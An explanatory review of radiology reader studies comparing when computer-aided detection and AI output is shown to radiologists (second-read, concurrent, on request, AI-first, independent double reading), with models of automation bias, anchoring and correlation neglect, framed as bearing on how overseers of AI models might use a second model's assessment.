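# When to show AI assistance: evidence from radiology reader studies and its bearing on human oversight of AI

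## How radiologists read with AI, and the orders in which its output can appear

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places on a medical image that may be abnormal. Radiologists in the United States have used it since 1998, first on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and later also on images of the lung and colon. Newer programs use the kind of machine learning that people now call AI. A clinic that buys such a program must decide whether to show its output after the radiologist has finished an unaided search, during the search, or before anyone has looked at the images. Researchers have compared these arrangements in experiments, in the records of ordinary clinics, and in trials within screening programmes.

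Overseers, the people who judge whether an AI model's output or conduct is acceptable, face a similar choice when a second model can also assess what they are judging. Should they see its assessment before, while or only after they form their own view, and how much can radiologists' experience help them decide?

### The reader's task

A screening mammogram is taken of a woman without symptoms and usually consists of four images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. The radiologist looks for masses, clusters of tiny calcium deposits (calcifications) and places where the tissue is pulled out of shape, compares the images with any earlier ones, and then decides whether the woman needs to come back for more tests. Nearly always, she does not. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that cancers make up under 1% of what a screening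 reader sees, and lists fatigue, distraction and the complexity of breast tissue among the reasons they are hard to find.

A diagnostic reading starts from a suspicion, either because a woman has felt a lump or because a screening reader has called her back. Most of the searching is already done, so the radiologist's main task is to judge from magnified views or an ultrasound scan whether the spot needs a biopsy.

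Screening readers miss cancers through both poor search and poor judgment. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD product for mammograms, it estimated that routine screening missed about 20 cancers for every 80 it found (FDA, 1998). In about half of the missed cases, the reader had overlooked the signs; in the rest, the signs looked benign. A mark on the image can correct an oversight, but it helps much less when the radiologist has already looked at the spot and thought it harmless.

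### Marks and scores

Older CAD programs drew small symbols on the image, such as a triangle over a group of calcifications, but did not show how suspicious each spot was. Programmers had to define in advance what the software should look for. In the first product, one routine searched for groups of at least three bright spots and another for larger objects with lines radiating from the centre (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023, *Expanding Horizons*), but plenty of harmless tissue also fits those descriptions.

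Current programs learn the relevant features from large sets of example images and score what they find. PowerLook Tomo Detection V2, for example, gives each finding a score from 0 to 100% and the whole examination a separate case score, according to a device summary that Innolitics reproduces. Current programs also make fewer marks than older ones. Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, ran an older program and an AI program on the same 245 screening mammograms from a US cancer centre. The older program averaged 0.92 false marks per image and the AI program averaged 0.29. The share of cancer-free examinations with no marks rose from 17% to 48%. Both programs marked all three cancers in the set, but three is far too few to show which program finds more. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* gives a lower count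 for older CAD of one to two false prompts per examination, whereas the figure from Mayo and colleagues implies nearly four.

Even at the lower rate, a mark is weak evidence of cancer. If 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, have about 40,000 images in total, the AI program would leave about 11,500 false marks, or nearly 200 for every woman with cancer. The older program would leave more than 36,000. Radiologists therefore spend most of their time with CAD dismissing its marks. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, they rejected 97.4% of them.

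### Counting hits and false alarms

The same 10,000 women serve to define the basic measures. The split between right and wrong answers below is invented, in round figures.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader recalls | 51 | 994 | 1,045 |
| Reader does not recall | 9 | 8,946 | 8,955 |
| All | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, here 51 of 60, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of truly normal cases that the reader calls normal, here 8,946 of 9,940, or 90%. The *recall rate* is the share of all women screened whom the reader calls back, rightly or wrongly, here about 10.5%.

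Because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer, a small change in specificity affects many people. Lowering specificity by one percentage point would recall about 99 more of the 9,940 healthy women. Raising sensitivity by one point would find 0.6 more cancers on average. An aid that raised sensitivity by five points and lowered specificity by one would therefore find three more cancers and send about 99 more healthy women for tests.

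Real programmes fall at very different points on this scale. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram. That programme recalled 3.1% of 22,673 women and found about five cancers per thousand. The cancer centre that supplied the mammograms for Mayo and colleagues recalled 8.6%.

In routine screening, nobody knows at once which women the reader wrongly sent home, so programmes wait to see who is later diagnosed with cancer. In Taiwan, a normal reading counts as a miss if doctors diagnose cancer within 12 months (*Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*). A reader study avoids this wait because clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, with and without an aid, and the researchers already know the correct diagnosis for each one.

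All these numbers depend on how readily a reader recalls. A reader who starts recalling more women gains sensitivity and loses specificity without getting better at telling cancer from normal tissue. To measure that ability separately, researchers ask readers to rate their suspicion of cancer in each case, say from 0 to 100, apply every possible cut-off to the ratings, and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity). The area under that curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random cancer gets a higher rating than a random normal case, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a reader who rates every cancer above every normal case and 0.5 for one who guesses. An aid can leave the AUC unchanged and still move readers along the curve, towards more cancers found and more false alarms, so a clinic cannot work out from the AUC alone how many more women it will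 recall.

### One mammogram, five orders

Suppose a mammogram contains a faint cancerous mass near the edge of the left breast and harmless calcium in the wall of an artery in the right breast. The software marks both and scores the mass 64 and the calcium 30.

In the *second-read order*, the radiologist first reads the four images unaided, recognises the artery, passes over the mass and decides not to recall the woman. The marks then appear. The radiologist looks again at both places, dismisses the artery a second time and may now recall the woman because of the mass. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* also records the accompanying rule that radiologists must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked. If readers obey this rule and search as carefully as they would without a second look to come, a missing mark cannot undo a correct first answer. The second look takes extra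 time at every marked spot.

In the *concurrent order* the marks are available from the start. The radiologist's eye may go straight to the mass, but it may also go to the artery, and the unmarked tissue then gets whatever attention is left. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* notes that readers cannot "unsee" marks, so there is no unaided answer to compare with the final one. Concurrent marks can save labour in tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that produces a stack of thin slices through the breast, because a mark can take the reader directly to the right slice. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, calls a read concurrent if the output is available "at any time during the interpretation process", so the term also covers a radiologist who chooses to search first and open the marks last.

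Display *on request* hides the marks until the reader asks. In the system that Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, tested, the radiologist queries a location, and any mark and score the software has for that location appear. Someone who queries the artery gets the 30 and may feel easier about leaving it alone. Someone who never noticed the mass never queries it, and the 64 stays hidden. So this design helps with judgment and does nothing for oversights. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, used a looser version in which people look at the image and then choose whether to see the software's marks. (Kunar's "automatic" and "confirm" conditions correspond to the concurrent and second-read orders.)

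In the *AI-first order*, the software scores the examination before anyone opens it, and the result determines who reads the case, how soon or how closely. This mammogram might go to the top of the day's list, or to two radiologists instead of one. If the software missed the mass, the mammogram might go to a single reader as low-risk, or to nobody. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian proposal in which only the examinations that the AI rates as high-risk go on to a radiologist. In another variant, a radiologist checks only the spots the AI has marked; *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide from 2023, noted that no product was yet licensed for that use. When the radiologist opens the case, the AI's marks may appear at once, later or not at all. An AI-first programme therefore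 usually includes one of the other orders, and a trial of such a programme tests both together.

In *independent double reading*, neither reader sees the other's answer. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram this way, and an AI can replace one of them. Here the radiologist answers "no recall", the AI's score is above the threshold for recall, and the disagreement goes to arbitration by a third reader or a meeting. The AI could not have influenced the radiologist, but the arbiters may well know what it flagged, in which case the question of when to show them its answer arises again. Arbitration also needs staff. In the two-reader programme with the 3.1% recall rate, 6.3% of mammograms went to a consensus conference because at least one radiologist had noticed something.

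### A false mark and a missing mark

Software can mislead a reader by marking harmless tissue or by leaving a cancer unmarked. If the radiologist accepts the mark on the artery, a healthy woman is called back for tests and specificity falls. Sensitivity falls if the software doesn't mark the mass and the radiologist, reassured by this, misses the cancer. Both are cases of *automation bias*, which means following an automated output when one's own evidence should have led to a different decision. An *automation-related miss* is the narrower case of an abnormality that the reader would have found unaided but misses because the AI did not mark it. Both errors can happen on one image, when a mark on harmless tissue draws the reader's attention away from an unmarked cancer.

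Radiologists can inspect a false mark and reject it, but an unmarked examination gives them nothing to inspect. The absence of marks is also harder to resist because it is real evidence that the woman does not have cancer. If the AI program that leaves 48% of cancer-free examinations unmarked also leaves 6 of the 60 cancer cases unmarked, about 1 in 800 women with an unmarked examination has cancer, compared with 1 in 167 of all women screened. It is therefore reasonable for a reader to be a little less vigilant with unmarked examinations, but that reader will still miss some of those six cancers. As programs produce fewer false marks, unmarked examinations become more common and probably more persuasive.

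The absence of a mark carries no information about findings the program does not look for. The first version of PowerLook Tomo Detection did not look for calcifications, and FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) for the product warns that radiologists must therefore review the complete set of images. A reader who forgets what a program covers may be reassured by a lack of marks for something it never checked.

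A total can also obscure automation-related misses. Suppose the reader in the table, who finds 51 cancers unaided, finds four more because the aid marked them but misses two of those 51 because it didn't. The total rises to 53 and sensitivity increases, but two women whose cancers the reader would have caught unaided receive a normal result. Only a comparison of the same cases read with and without the aid will reveal those two misses.

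### From second reader to first

Researchers began serious work on automated detection in mammograms in the mid-1980s. The FDA approved the first commercial product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, on 26 June 1998, but only as a second reader. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes it as bringing regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading, to reduce "observational oversights". This order suited the equipment described in SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*. The machine scanned the X-ray films with a laser and took about six minutes to process the four views, and radiologists viewed the films on a light table and the marks on separate monitors. Reimbursement followed in 2002, and by 2012, Retson and Eghtedari report, 83% of practices used CAD, though enthusiasm faded as false marks accumulated. Concurrent products came much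 later. QView Medical (2016) announced the first CAD system with FDA approval for concurrent reading, an aid for breast ultrasound, and when the FDA approved PowerLook for tomosynthesis in March 2017, it noted that no other concurrent software for mammography existed. By 2022 the FDA was treating triage software, which can decide which cases a radiologist opens first, as a separate class of device. In 2026 Yao and Chae commented on studies from Norway and France that tried AI as a triage step or as a second reader within double-reading programmes.

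## Why the order should matter: models of search, anchoring and combined judgment

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. A radiologist who took in the whole mammogram, knew exactly how reliable the software was and weighed both correctly would make the same decision whether they saw the software's marks first or last. Order matters because real radiologists take in only part of an image, and because an early answer, their own or the software's, affects where they look next and how they weigh what they find.

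### Three ways to miss a cancer

The usual account of missed findings comes from eye tracking. Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that may be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they sorted the misses into three types. In a *search error*, the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule. In a *recognition error*, it settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule but for less than 600 milliseconds, too briefly for the radiologist to distinguish the nodule from its background. In a *decision error*, the gaze stayed longer, so the radiologist had presumably noticed something and judged it harmless. Search errors made up about 30% of the misses, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%.

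These boundaries are rough. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* objects that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off will put some misses in the wrong group. It is also hard to say when someone has "looked at" a spot. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) cites one study in which radiologists found nodules best within 3.5 degrees of their gaze, and another in which detection had halved at 5 degrees.

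The mix of errors also depends on the type of image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view that search, recognition and decision errors are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. Decision errors seem to be rarer in stacks of slices, where tissue no longer overlaps. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, readers of breast tomosynthesis missed calcifications equally often through search and recognition errors, but missed masses mainly through recognition errors.

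Marks correct oversights better than they correct judgments, so they should repair most search errors and few decision errors. They should also repair many recognition errors, because they give the reader a reason to look for longer. If marks repaired every search and recognition error on the chest X-rays and no decision errors, readers would catch 55% of the nodules that they had missed and the software had found. Assuming that marks repair no decision errors may be a little pessimistic. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment by Kundel and colleagues in which radiologists performed better after seeing the places where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything. Other experiments with eye-movement feedback found little benefit.

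### How marks affect the search elsewhere

Concurrent marks can draw attention away from unmarked tissue, and Kunar suggests that people may be unable to ignore them. Readers also have difficulty noticing what they have skipped. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on the places they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

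A mark might also make readers quicker to dismiss what lies outside it, even without changing where they look. Radiologists who find one abnormality similarly become less likely to report a second one in the same image. The original explanation was that they felt satisfied and stopped searching, but *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cites a study in which they had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

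Eye tracking with AI marks has given mixed results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With it, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion instead of 4.4. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so on balance the narrower search did no harm in that set of cases. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), AI marks widened the search of chest X-rays. When three radiologists saw boxes from the start, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but then took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. This comparison includes only images with a correct box, and all three read the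 images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Some of the difference may therefore come from reading the same images a second time, but the result does at least show that AI marks don't always narrow the search.

### A simple count of gains and losses

A small model shows what has to be true for one order to find more cancers than the other. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *m* be the number of cancers that the AI marks and the reader alone would miss, and *u* the number that the AI leaves unmarked and the reader alone would find. In the second-read order, the reader acts on a share *a*₂ of the helpful marks. In the concurrent order the reader acts on a share *a*₁, but loses a share *c* of the unmarked cancers through reduced search. Compared with reading alone, the gains are:

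- second-read order: *a*₂*m*
- concurrent order: *a*₁*m* − *cu*

Suppose 60 women have cancer and the reader finds 48 of them without AI. The AI marks 45 of those 48 and 6 of the other 12, so *m* is 6 and *u* is 3. Let *a*₂ be 0.5 and *a*₁ be 0.7. *a*₁ is plausibly larger because people who have already answered tend to defend their answer. The students in Kunar's study missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when the marks came after a first answer and 6% when they were there from the start.

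The second-read order then finds 48 + 3 = 51 cancers, and the concurrent order finds 48 + 4.2 − 3*c*. They tie when *c* is 0.4. If readers lose less than that share of the unmarked cancers, concurrent display finds more. In general the tie falls at *c* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)*m*/*u*, so the answer depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI marks, of the reader's 48 finds | AI marks, of the reader's 12 misses | *m* | *u* | Found, second-read | Found, concurrent | Tie at *c* = |
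|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 50 | 50.8 − 12*c* | 0.07 |
| 45 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 51 | 52.2 − 3*c* | 0.40 |
| 47 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 52.5 | 54.3 − *c* | none |

With the weakest AI, even a slight loss of vigilance makes concurrent display the worse choice, and if *c* is above 0.23 the reader would do better with no AI. With the strongest AI, concurrent display is better even if the reader completely stops looking at unmarked tissue. Readers probably search less as they learn that the software is good, so *c* should rise down the table, but the loss cannot exceed *u*. In Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*, readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39% with AI support. This corresponds to a *c* of about 0.45, close to the tie in the middle row.

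The model is biased towards the second-read order in one respect, because it assumes that the reader's first search is as careful as it would be if no marks were coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image when they knew that CAD would come afterwards, as if it were a safety net. Even a slightly less careful first search loses cancers. Suppose it misses 5% of the 48 cancers it would otherwise have found, or 2.4. The AI marks nearly all of these, but the reader acts on only half the marks, so about 1.3 stay lost and the total falls from 51 to 49.7. In the middle row, this loss is slightly larger than the loss from a *c* of 0.4 in the concurrent order.

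False recalls have to be counted separately. The newer program described earlier left 48% of cancer-free examinations unmarked, so about 5,170 of 9,940 women without cancer would have at least one false mark. Suppose the reader alone would have sent 4,500 of these women home, but recalls 1% of those 4,500 after a second look at the marks. That adds 45 false recalls, or 15 for each of the three extra cancers found. If concurrent marks are 1.4 times as persuasive, as *a*₁ and *a*₂ imply for true marks, there would be 63 extra false recalls.

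But the concurrent order can also prevent false recalls, because a missing mark may reassure a reader about harmless tissue that looked suspicious. If the reader alone would recall 300 healthy women whose images have no marks, dropping 6% of those recalls would offset the 18 additional ones. In the second-reader order, a reader who follows the rule never to drop a finding because it is unmarked would not avoid these recalls. The same reassurance also leads readers to miss some unmarked cancers.

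### Anchoring on the first answer

Search explains *c*. The gap between *a*₁ and *a*₂ has more to do with *anchoring*, the pull of the first answer a person sees or gives on their final answer. The anchor can be the software's mark in the concurrent order, but it is the reader's own first answer in the second-read order. Anchoring in the second-read order therefore protects readers from bad marks but also makes them dismiss some good ones.

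Some evidence that AI output makes a strong anchor comes from a shopping study. *First Impressions* (2026) tested people who saw an AI summary of a product and reviews by other users, in either order. The summary influenced them much more when it came first. The reviews had about the same influence in both positions, so people were not simply favoring whatever they saw first.

A large weight on AI advice does not by itself prove a bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people who estimated a quantity from pathology images gave their own independent estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. If the two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, weighting them about equally is the best people can do. It is more worrying that the AI's figure pulled participants toward it whether it would improve or worsen their estimates, and that this pull seemed to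 grow under time pressure, when people have less chance to check.

### Two opinions about the same image

We can't judge whether a reader gives the AI too much weight without knowing the right weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who do not. A flag is therefore 70 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the doctor's flag raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 70:999, a probability of 6.5%. If the AI also flags the person, and its flag is independent of the doctor's, the odds are multiplied by 70 again and the probability rises to 83.1%.

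The two answers are independent if, once we know whether the person is sick, knowing the doctor's answer doesn't help predict the AI's. This is doubtful when both look at the same image. Suppose the same harmless features mislead both, so that the AI flags 30% of the healthy people the doctor flagged and 85% of the sick people the doctor flagged. Each can still be as accurate alone as before. But the second flag now multiplies the odds of disease by less than three, and the probability of disease after two flags is about 17%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83%. Agreement that a case is normal is also less reassuring than it seems. In the example of 60 cancers, the reader misses 12 and the AI misses 9. They would share about two misses if their errors were unrelated, but they share six.

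Shared errors also change the comparison between orders. The difference between *m* and *u* always equals the AI's total minus the reader's, here 51 − 48 = 3. If the errors were unrelated and the totals stayed the same, *m* would be 10.2 and *u* would be 7.2. The second-read order would then find 53.1 cancers instead of 51, and the two orders would tie at *c* = 0.28 instead of 0.4. An AI whose mistakes differ from the reader's therefore helps more, but showing its output early is riskier because the reader finds more cancers that the AI misses.

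Independent double reading avoids the problem of weighting advice by keeping the two opinions apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares it with ordinary advice using a simple formula. An advised person is right when the person and the AI are both right, when the person rejects wrong advice, or when the person accepts a correction. In double reading, a second person decides the cases on which the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, with independent errors, double reading is right 91% of the time. An advised person who accepts half of the useful corrections and is misled by a tenth of the harmful ones is right 87% of the time. This advantage depends largely on the assumption that errors are independent. Cases on which one person and the AI disagree are probably hard for the next person too, and if the second person is right on only 60% of them,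 the accuracy of double reading drops to about 85%.

### Counting shared evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating two overlapping opinions as if they were independent. Amin and colleagues work out when it makes AI help harmful. In their model a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the penalty is the square of the error. The person and the AI each see some of a large stock of small clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for that of the person's evidence and τ_A for that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. The person combines all three as if nothing overlapped. With *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected loss is

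1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The first term would be the whole loss if all the evidence were new, and the second is the loss added by the overlap. Without the AI, the loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The AI therefore helps, however weak it is, when λ is below one half. When λ is above one half, it helps only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

In one of their settings, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.67. The person alone has a loss of 0.5. An AI half as precise as the person raises this to 0.507, even though its evidence is real and partly new. An equally precise AI lowers it to 0.482. Once the AI is about 1.1 times as precise as the person, it does better alone than the two do together, and if λ is above 0.75, the pair is never the best choice. None of this would happen to someone who allowed for the overlap correctly, because that person could never do worse with the AI than without it.

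The model does not represent when each opinion arrives, so it cannot be used to compare display orders directly. According to the paper, however, overlap may change when people shift their attention, which suggests that display order could affect it. Marks that are visible from the start lead the reader to evidence the AI has already used, which should raise λ. A reader who searches first is more likely to contribute independent information.

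*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and lets trust vary. A trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence its full weight, and a trust of 0.5 gives it half. For someone who ignores overlap completely, a weak AI does harm only if the overlap λ exceeds 1 − (trust/2), which is 0.5 at full trust and 0.75 at half trust. Distrust can therefore offset part of the double-counting, but it also loses some of the benefit of a strong AI.

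They then applied the model to 2,199 answers that online workers gave to multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Help from the AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight its accuracy warranted, a clear case of *automation neglect*. With GPT-4o they reached 85%, while GPT-4o alone reached 88%. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much remained, because the estimated overlap was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The workers also always answered first, so some of the underweighting may be anchoring on their own answers. Radiologists and image software share far more evidence than a worker and a chatbot, so double-counting may well matter more for radiologists.

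### Advice that ends the search early

Early advice can have a downside even for readers who weigh it correctly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a decision-maker who receives advice, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. This person follows Bayes' rule and knows how reliable the advice is. Gathering information takes effort, so the person stops when more is no longer worth it. Chen and colleagues judge the result only by the quality of the final decision, since a patient does not benefit from the doctor's saved effort.

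In this model, advice can lower the average quality of decisions when there are three possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, such as sick or healthy. In the paper's example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, for which treatment is worth 1, a 60% chance of a condition that treatment makes worse, for which it is worth −3, and a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which it is worth 3. Without AI, the doctor runs tests, and the average value of the decision is 0.364. If an AI identifies the severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients at once. For the remaining patients, treatment looks so likely to do harm that the doctor sends them home without tests, including those with the mild condition whom tests would have identified. The average value falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is still better off, because the effort saved outweighs this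 loss.

A second example has three serious categories and one routine one. Advice that makes the routine category seem more likely draws attention away from telling the serious ones apart, and decision quality falls by 0.6%. Chen and colleagues also prove that whenever some advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower decision quality.

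When there are only two states, cancer or no cancer, the concurrent order always beats the reader alone, as the middle row of the table above shows. But this result only compares advice with no advice, so it doesn't show whether the same advice would help more after the search. It also fails for readers who overrate the software. And screening involves more than two possibilities when the radiologist must say where the abnormality is and whether there is a second one.

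## Laboratory comparisons of second-read and concurrent detection aids

Several groups have compared second-read and concurrent aids by having radiologists read the same images both ways, usually weeks apart so that they would forget the cases. Most of these experiments used computed tomography (CT), which produces a stack of thin cross-sectional images where small abnormalities are easy to overlook.

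### Polyps in the colon

CT colonography is a CT scan of the colon that radiologists check for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *CT colonography* (2008), Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists read 25 scans containing 69 polyps twice, six weeks apart. The radiologists used the detection aid from the start in one reading (concurrent) and only after an unaided read in the other (second-read). Concurrent reading took 2.9 minutes less per scan than second-read.

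The effect on accuracy was less clear. The odds of finding a polyp in the concurrent order were 0.76 times those in the second-read order, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.57 to 1.01. If readers find 60% of polyps in the second-read order, an odds ratio of 0.76 means they find 53% in the concurrent order, but the data are also consistent with 46% or with no difference. For polyps of at least 6 mm, the ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.3. The AUC, however, was higher in the concurrent order (0.88) than in the second-read order (0.86) or unaided (0.83). Readers can find fewer polyps and still have a higher AUC if they rate their findings better, but these intervals overlap too much to support this or any other explanation.

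In a larger experiment, 16 experienced radiologists read scans from 112 patients, half of whom had polyps. Each radiologist read every scan three times (unaided, second-read and concurrent), in random order and at least a month apart. The separate unaided reading gives a cleaner baseline than Taylor and colleagues had, because their unaided result came from the first step of a second-read session, when the radiologists knew that marks would follow and may have searched less carefully.

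The share of patients with polyps whom the radiologists identified rose by 7.0 percentage points with second-read marks and by 4.5 points with concurrent marks. Specificity fell by 2.5 and 2.2 points respectively, although either fall could be due to chance. Among patients with polyps of at least 6 mm, the gain was 7.1 points with second-read marks, which was statistically significant, and 4.2 points with concurrent marks, which was not.

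The result favours the second-read order but does not establish that it is better. The investigators concluded that concurrent marks are less effective, but they compared each order only with unaided reading. The two overall gains differ by 2.5 percentage points, or 1.4 of the 56 patients with polyps, and each gain is uncertain by three or four points.

### Nodules in the lung

In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013) gave six radiologists, three of them still in training, 50 chest scans with 207 nodules. Each radiologist read the scans twice, once with the detection aid as a second read and once with it concurrently. Readings averaged 210 seconds with the second-read aid and 132 seconds with the concurrent aid. Accuracy was about the same, at 0.72 for second-read and 0.70 for concurrent on a measure similar to the AUC that also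 requires readers to point to the right place. Nobody read the scans unaided, so the experiment can't show whether the aid helped in either condition.

An experiment by Giovanni Foti and colleagues at the University of Verona seems to contradict this result. Reading with second-read marks was more sensitive but much slower than reading with concurrent marks, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in 2010. But two qualified radiologists did the unaided and second-read readings, while two trainees did the concurrent ones, so any difference could come from the readers rather than the order. The trainees never read unaided, so it is also unclear how much the marks helped them.

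*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review from October 2026, reports that the two qualified radiologists in the Verona data found 74% of 258 nodules unaided and 86% with second-read marks. The software alone found 63%. If the whole improvement came from the marks, the software must have marked at least 31 nodules that the radiologists had missed and left unmarked at least 59 that they had found. The radiologists could have missed many of those unmarked nodules if seeing the marks from the start, as in concurrent reading, had narrowed their search.

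The same review describes a more balanced comparison by Hsu and colleagues in Taiwan, with three trainees, three senior radiologists and 150 patients. Sensitivity was 64% unaided, 82% in the second-read order and 80% in the concurrent order. Ridley, in *ECR*, describes a larger experiment from 2022, in which 20 radiologists read 232 scans twice, a month apart, with newer AI software from Siemens. The AUC rose from 0.76 unaided to 0.811 with second-read marks and 0.809 with concurrent marks. False alarms per scan rose from 0.44 unaided to 0.65 with second-read marks and 0.55 with concurrent marks. Siemens employees took part in the research, but the company sells the same software for both orders, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

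### Faint masses and clear ones

The model in the previous section predicts that concurrent display does better when the software is much better than the reader. One experiment tested something close to this by adding artificial masses to 100 normal mammograms, making one set with faint masses and another with clearer ones. Seven readers searched both sets unaided, with the software as a second read, and with concurrent display. The software found slightly over 70% of the masses in each set. The unaided readers found 42% of the faint masses and 75% of the clearer ones, so the software was far better than the readers on the faint masses and slightly worse on the clearer ones.

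With faint masses, sensitivity rose to 54% in the second-read order and 59% in the concurrent order (confidence interval for the difference, 1 to 10 points). With clear masses, it rose to 79% and 80%, respectively. The pattern fits the prediction, although the orders did not differ significantly on a broader accuracy measure in either set.

These figures count only findings that a reader gave a suspicion score of at least 50. If every finding counts, the concurrent advantage with faint masses disappears, with sensitivity at 71% for second-read and 70% for concurrent. Readers who saw the marks after their own search evidently recorded many more masses but gave them low scores. The software had found masses that readers alone had missed or rated low, and these made up at least 31% of all faint masses. Second-read marks raised sensitivity at the cut-off of 50 by only 12 percentage points, so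 at most 38% of those extra masses can have reached that score. Anchoring on a first answer would produce this pattern. It would matter in a clinic because a radiologist who records a spot but rates it as probably harmless may not call the woman back for more tests.

The table gives the main result of each direct comparison. "Alone" means unaided reading, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Experiment | Readers, cases | Measure | Alone | Second-read | Concurrent | Reading time |
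|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon CT, Taylor and colleagues | 10, 25 | AUC | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | Concurrent 2.9 min shorter than second-read |
| Colon CT, larger experiment | 16, 112 | Sensitivity gain, by patient | – | +7.0 points | +4.5 points | – |
| Lung CT, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2013 | 6, 50 | Accuracy including location | – | 0.72 | 0.70 | Second-read 210 s, concurrent 132 s |
| Lung CT, Verona (different readers for concurrent) | 4, 100 | Sensitivity | 74% | 86% | – | Alone 135 s, second-read 330 s, concurrent 195 s |
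| Lung CT, Hsu and colleagues | 6, 150 | Sensitivity | 64% | 82% | 80% | – |
| Lung CT, Ridley | 20, 232 | AUC | 0.76 | 0.811 | 0.809 | – |
| Mammograms, faint artificial masses | 7, 100 | Sensitivity | 42% | 54% | 59% | – |
| Mammograms, clear artificial masses | 7, 100 | Sensitivity | 75% | 79% | 80% | – |

In experiments that include all three conditions, whether readers see marks usually matters more than when they see them. Second reading is slightly more sensitive on real scans, but that difference might well be due to chance. Concurrent reading's time advantage is much larger and more consistent. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reached a similar conclusion in 2023, describing concurrent reading as faster in several studies, often with "minimally poorer performance", while noting that the comparisons were few and their results varied.

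### Concurrent marks against no marks

Many more experiments compare one arrangement with unaided reading. *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Conant, Toledano and colleagues, 2019) tested the second version of PowerLook Tomo Detection with 24 radiologists and 260 breast tomosynthesis examinations, 65 of which showed cancer. The radiologists read each case with and without concurrent AI output, at least four weeks apart. With AI, the AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.852, sensitivity from 77.0% to 85.0% and specificity from 62.7% to 69.6%. Reading time fell from 64 to 30 seconds. The manufacturer paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

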